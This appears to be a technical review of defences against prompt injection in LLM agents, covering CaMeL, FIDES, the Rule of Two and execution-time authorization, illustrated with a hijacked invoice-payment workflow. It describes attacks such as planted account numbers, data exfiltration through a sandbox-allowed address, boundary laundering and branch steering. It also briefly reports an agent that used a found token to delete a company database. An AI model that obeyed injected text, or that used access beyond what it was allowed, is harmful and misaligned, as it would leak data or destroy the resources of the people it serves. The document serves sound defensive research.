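Model makers argue for relying on models to resist prompt injection because newer models resist it better. In the makers' own tests, fewer indirect attacks worked on GPT-6 Sol than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and fewer coding attacks worked on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. An improved model also protects every workflow that uses it, including those whose owners never set up a gateway or an approval step. The agent stays useful too, because a model that recognises malicious instructions could read outside mail alongside internal files and ignore them.

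Model developers don't claim that training alone is enough. Google combines it with other layers of defence. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

Critics such as David C and Willison object that training and filters make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out. Dziemian and colleagues, some of whom work for model makers, draw a similar conclusion from the attacks that worked across model families. They call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it.

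A case reported by VentureBeat supports them. PromptArmor found an injection that made Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, send private data out through an Anthropic address that the sandbox allowed. It worked on Claude Haiku and on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition. Willison thought it unfair to tell users who aren't programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

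The critics have the better argument wherever a single successful attack is expensive. By the competition's figures, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Opus 4.5 in the reading agent would have cut successful attacks by a factor of 17 for very little work, and any company should make such a change. But the manufacturer would still be relying on a probability that it can't measure for its own invoices and that changes whenever someone finds a new attack. The rule that payments go only to the account on file doesn't depend on that probability.

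## CaMeL and related designs: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A rule that payments go only to the account on file still works after an injection has fooled the model. Several research groups have built whole agents on this principle, using ordinary software to decide which actions the agent can take. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each of their designs restricts what the agent can do.

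### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that lays out the tool calls.
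2. The interpreter runs this program and makes the calls.
3. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter gives the document to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a rule that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

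Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. The split alone keeps an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but not from changing the data that a planned step uses. CaMeL added the labels and rules to guard against such changes.

### Invoice 2058 under CaMeL

Suppose the manufacturer runs its invoice workflow as a single CaMeL agent, and a thief has put a false bank account number on the scan of invoice 2058. The planning model might write this program:

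```
scan    = open_scan("2058")
fields  = ask_quarantined_model("order, amount, account", scan)
order   = get_order(fields.order)
book(order, fields.amount)
pay(fields.account, fields.amount)
```

At the last line, the interpreter has these arguments:

```
Argument   Value                 Source         Must match
account    the thief's number    invoice 2058   supplier's record
amount     8,400 euros           invoice 2058   purchase order
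```

The company's payment rule accepts an account number from an invoice only if the supplier's record contains the same number. The record doesn't contain this one, so the interpreter refuses the call. The rule would also catch a misread digit. If an honest supplier had changed banks, the rule would block the payment until a clerk confirmed the new account.

A small-print request for the price list fails for a different reason. The planning model wrote the program before the scan was opened, so no line in the program fetches the price list. The quarantined model may follow the request, but it can only return a wrong value.

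An accounts department makes the same request for every invoice, so a developer could write this program once and leave out the planning model. CaMeL's planner is more useful where employees ask for something different each time.

### How labels combine

Programs constantly combine values, so the interpreter needs a rule for labelling the result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define one using two sets, the people who may have written a value (W) and the people allowed to read it (R):

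```
Possible writers     W = W1 ∪ W2    anyone who may have written either part
Permitted readers    R = R1 ∩ R2    only people who may read both parts
```

For example, suppose the payment agent's confirmation email combines the supplier's remark with the price list:

| Text | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's remark | Supplier | Accounts, supplier |
| Price list | Sales | Accounts, sales |
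| Combined email | Supplier, sales | Accounts |

The email is untrusted because of the remark and confidential because of the price list. Costa and colleagues give two example policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy blocks this email because the supplier isn't allowed to read the price list. This policy limits what an injection can leak, although the injection can still steer the agent.

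Over a long job, nearly all data ends up labeled untrusted and secret, as happens with merged notes in an agent's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. It suggests measuring how much a value reveals about each source, or giving less restrictive labels to signed documents from known authors.

### Results on AgentDojo

Several teams have run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four simulated settings (office work, banking, Slack and travel). *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks three times each on two models, with CaMeL's rules on and off. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 without attacks.

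| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that worked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, whole benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, rules on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, rules off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, whole benchmark | Not tested | 49 of 97 |

The security results are very good, but an assistant that completes only a third to a half of its tasks would frustrate most office workers. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 tasks failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and the rules blocked another 26, although none contained an attack. A better model could fix the bad plans, but the company would have to change its rules to allow the blocked tasks.

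Few attacks worked even with the rules off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a step that would never appear in the plan. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan has no step that sends money.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who rewrites an injection after learning whether it worked. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Rewording an injection, which has defeated many filters, helps little against CaMeL because its interpreter doesn't rely on wording to block attacks.

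CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as it did without a defence.

A filter can stop fewer attacks than CaMeL but let the agent complete more tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* tested both approaches on newly written attacks, 17.5 percent of which succeeded without a defence. With CaMeL, 2.5 percent succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. With the filter PromptArmor, which shares its name with the security company, 7.5 percent succeeded and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks. That attack success rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies, but not for one that pays invoices.

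Copying only part of CaMeL's design may achieve little. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style rule that checked an agent's shell commands but left the rest of the agent unchanged, and the rule hardly affected the attack success rate. This result applies to that adaptation, not to the full CaMeL system.

### Several agents, each protected by CaMeL

The manufacturer's real workflow has an orchestrator and three agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that running CaMeL separately on each agent leaves a security gap between them.

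In their demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains an injection, and the orchestrator's program puts the summary into a message to a notification agent. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the injection and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. The remarks line between the reading agent and the ledger agent would allow the same attack.

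Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message into an instruction and a set of variables:

```
Instruction    Approve the invoice in "fields" if it matches the order.
Variables      fields = values from the scan, source: invoice 2058
```

The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the sender's interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Values keep their labels when they move to the next agent, so a payment rule can still detect that an account number came from a scan two agents earlier.

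The team adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The tests used no rules for individual tools, so they measure only the separation of instructions from data. The attacks were also fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any added defense.

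On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL assumes that every agent takes instructions from a single parent. It doesn't yet cover agents that share a memory or contact one another freely.

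### FIDES: deciding one step at a time

A CaMeL agent can't add a step when a document shows the task needs one. Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. If a tool's result is less trusted or more secret than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still read trusted results directly.

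When a FIDES agent is asked to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it fetches the emails into a variable and has an isolated model write the summary into a second variable. It then sends the contents of the second variable, without the planning model ever reading the emails.

When the planning model needs information from a document, it can send the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a scan is an invoice or a reminder. A supplier who tampered with the scan could cause a wrong answer but could not get their own text through to the planning model. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a company can let a yes-or-no answer influence an action while blocking free text from the same source.

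Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped all the prompt injections in AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues note that this result excludes two attacks that the FIDES team considered outside its policies' scope. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a simple agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16 percent more on OpenAI's o1. Hiding results in variables reduced task completion by 6.3 percent relative to the simple agent when the policies were off.

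FIDES tracks where data goes, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a supplier only when the company's balance is low, the supplier learns something about the balance even from an empty email. Costa and colleagues deliberately left such leaks out of scope, because preventing them would block most calls to outside tools once an agent had read anything secret.

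*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a FIDES-style tracker on 400 scenarios that included such indirect influence. The tracker scored 0.522 and the paper's own tool scored 0.928, where 1 means no missed flows and no false alarms. However, the paper built its scenarios around the kinds of flow its tool looks for. The tool also examines a run only afterwards, so it can't stop a payment.

### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

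A company can apply the same principle without building an interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, with CaMeL as an example of code-then-execute.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice if the request itself is hostile |
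| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get one document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only by reference | Corrupt the value behind the reference |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Corrupt values that the program uses |
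| Context-minimization | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits the accounts mailbox. The paper's example is an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a false invoice.

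Meta's Rule of Two is easier to use because it applies to a whole session instead of individual values. It is also less precise because it requires approval for every payment to an account number from a scan, whereas CaMeL's labels allow the payment without approval when the number matches the supplier's record.

Meta does allow an agent's permissions to change during a session. For example, a purchasing agent could research suppliers on the web without access to company data. The software would then cut off its outside communication before giving it access to the company's prices. The change has to be one-way, because any hostile text from the web stays in the prompt. Meta adds that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes.

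### The work of writing rules

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's rules for AgentDojo consist of 28 policies for tools that change something, and another 46 functions need labels for their output. A real company has more tools, and every new MCP server adds to them. The interpreter enforces each rule as written, even if the rule is too loose.

A CaMeL rule also applies to one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express a requirement such as "every booked invoice must eventually be paid or returned to a clerk". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a map of everything the program could do and checks requirements against it before the first tool runs. If a requirement fails, the planning model gets the failing path and tries again.

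Researchers tested CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, on seven unsafe plans for responding to security alerts, including one that isolated a computer without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen requirements that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what the extension adds but not how often companies need it.

Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program changes a variable labeled public only if the company's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and keeps its public label, even though the unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter, with a machine-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's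 Python-based language with one designed for security, because several features of Python make such guarantees difficult.

### Open-ended tasks and false documents

Ma and colleagues classify tasks by how much they depend on outside content. If a user asks to change their address and gives the new one, the request contains everything needed. "Pay the bill in this file" takes the amount and recipient from the file. "Do everything on my to-do list" takes even the actions from the list, so a planning model that hasn't read the list can't write the program.

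Peters-Gill and colleagues expect part of the problem to shrink, because stronger models lost fewer tasks under their design. Garby and colleagues propose endorsement, in which the program explicitly marks a value from an untrusted source as acceptable for a particular action. The planning model must write the endorsement into the program before outside text can influence the model.

The RANDORI agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks against RANDORI worked. Both times, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but could not do the legitimate task either.

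CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the threats they set out to stop. Garby and colleagues report that four independent systems failed on the same few cases, which they interpret as a limit of tracking where data comes from. Accepting that limit is reasonable for a general assistant, which has nothing to compare the file with, but an accounts department can check the file against the supplier's record.

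Even with that check, a dishonest supplier could bill for a larger order that it hasn't delivered yet by printing that order's number and amount on the invoice. The account, the amount and the supplier would all match the company's records, so the interpreter would allow the payment. The company would also need a rule that compares the invoice with the goods it has received.

### Images, recordings and screens

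Labels are less precise for images. FIDES can label each field of a database record separately, but a scan has no fields until a model has read it. Every value from the scan therefore gets the same label, whether the supplier or a thief put it there. A meeting recording has the same problem, since one file contains every speaker's words.

Agents that work through a screen are even harder to constrain. A click at a given position could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, so a rule based only on the position can't separate safe clicks from harmful ones. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. Its planning model writes a program with branches for whatever the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.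 The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

An attacker can't add a branch to the program but can influence which existing branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice can lead the agent to a malicious site through a legitimate step in the plan. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, and built attacks aimed at each. Without usable rules for clicks, they expect any protection to be probabilistic.

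### Authorization at the moment of execution

An interpreter can refuse a call only if the call goes through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token in a file and called the cloud provider directly. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that most agent software has this weakness. Orchestrators plan and assign work, protocols such as MCP and A2A define how software formats and delivers a request, and identity systems determine who may act, but none of them checks whether a particular action should run at that moment.

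Faramesh puts a compulsory check in front of the tools:

1. It converts the proposed action into a standard form, so that two differently written requests for the same transfer become identical, and calculates a hash of it.
2. It compares the action with the company's rules and the current state of its systems, then permits it, refuses it or holds it for a person.
3. If it permits the action, it signs an approval tied to that hash. The tool rejects any request without a matching approval.
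4. It records the decision. If the check breaks down or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

On one computer, a decision took a median of 2.2 milliseconds. A million copies of one request never caused it to run twice, so the design would prevent the replayed approval described in the A2A section. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. But Fatmi also reports that in normal operation, 99.93 percent of attempts did not run without a valid approval. By that measure, 7 in 10,000 ran without one, which doesn't fit the result for direct calls. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults deliberately introduced in the test. Fatmi works for Faramesh Labs, and these are tests of a prototype.

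Fatmi's claim that orchestrators cannot supply this check is true of those that only plan and delegate. A vendor could build a check into an orchestrator, similar to the one in CaMeL's interpreter. Even then, the check would protect the company only if the bank connection and the accounting system refused every request that had not passed it.

Fatmi does not settle whether an action is the right one. If the company's rules don't mention the supplier's record, Faramesh will always approve a payment to the thief.

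In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace many attacks to agents keeping the same permissions after reading something that makes them less trustworthy. They divide an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true), intention (what it plans) and permission (what the system lets it do), and find that research on defences has concentrated on belief and intention.

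They also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. For example, an agent could run another program and delete all files only if that program finishes. Predicting the deletion would require predicting whether an arbitrary program finishes, which is impossible in general. A check at the moment of execution can still refuse the deletion, because it doesn't have to predict anything.

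Shi and colleagues propose that permissions should vary with trust:

```
(trust in the information × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action
```

The system runs the action if the result is high, blocks it if the result is low, and leaves the decision to a person if it falls in between. Suppose the trust scores for an invoice are 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.72. Looking up an order has a risk of 0.2, and dividing 0.72 by that risk gives 3.6, so the lookup could run automatically. A transfer with a risk of 0.9 gives 0.8, and the system would block it if the minimum were 1.

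If a model estimates these trust scores by reading the invoice, an attacker will write an invoice that earns a high score. Source labels would be a safer basis, because a supplier can't change them by rewording the text.
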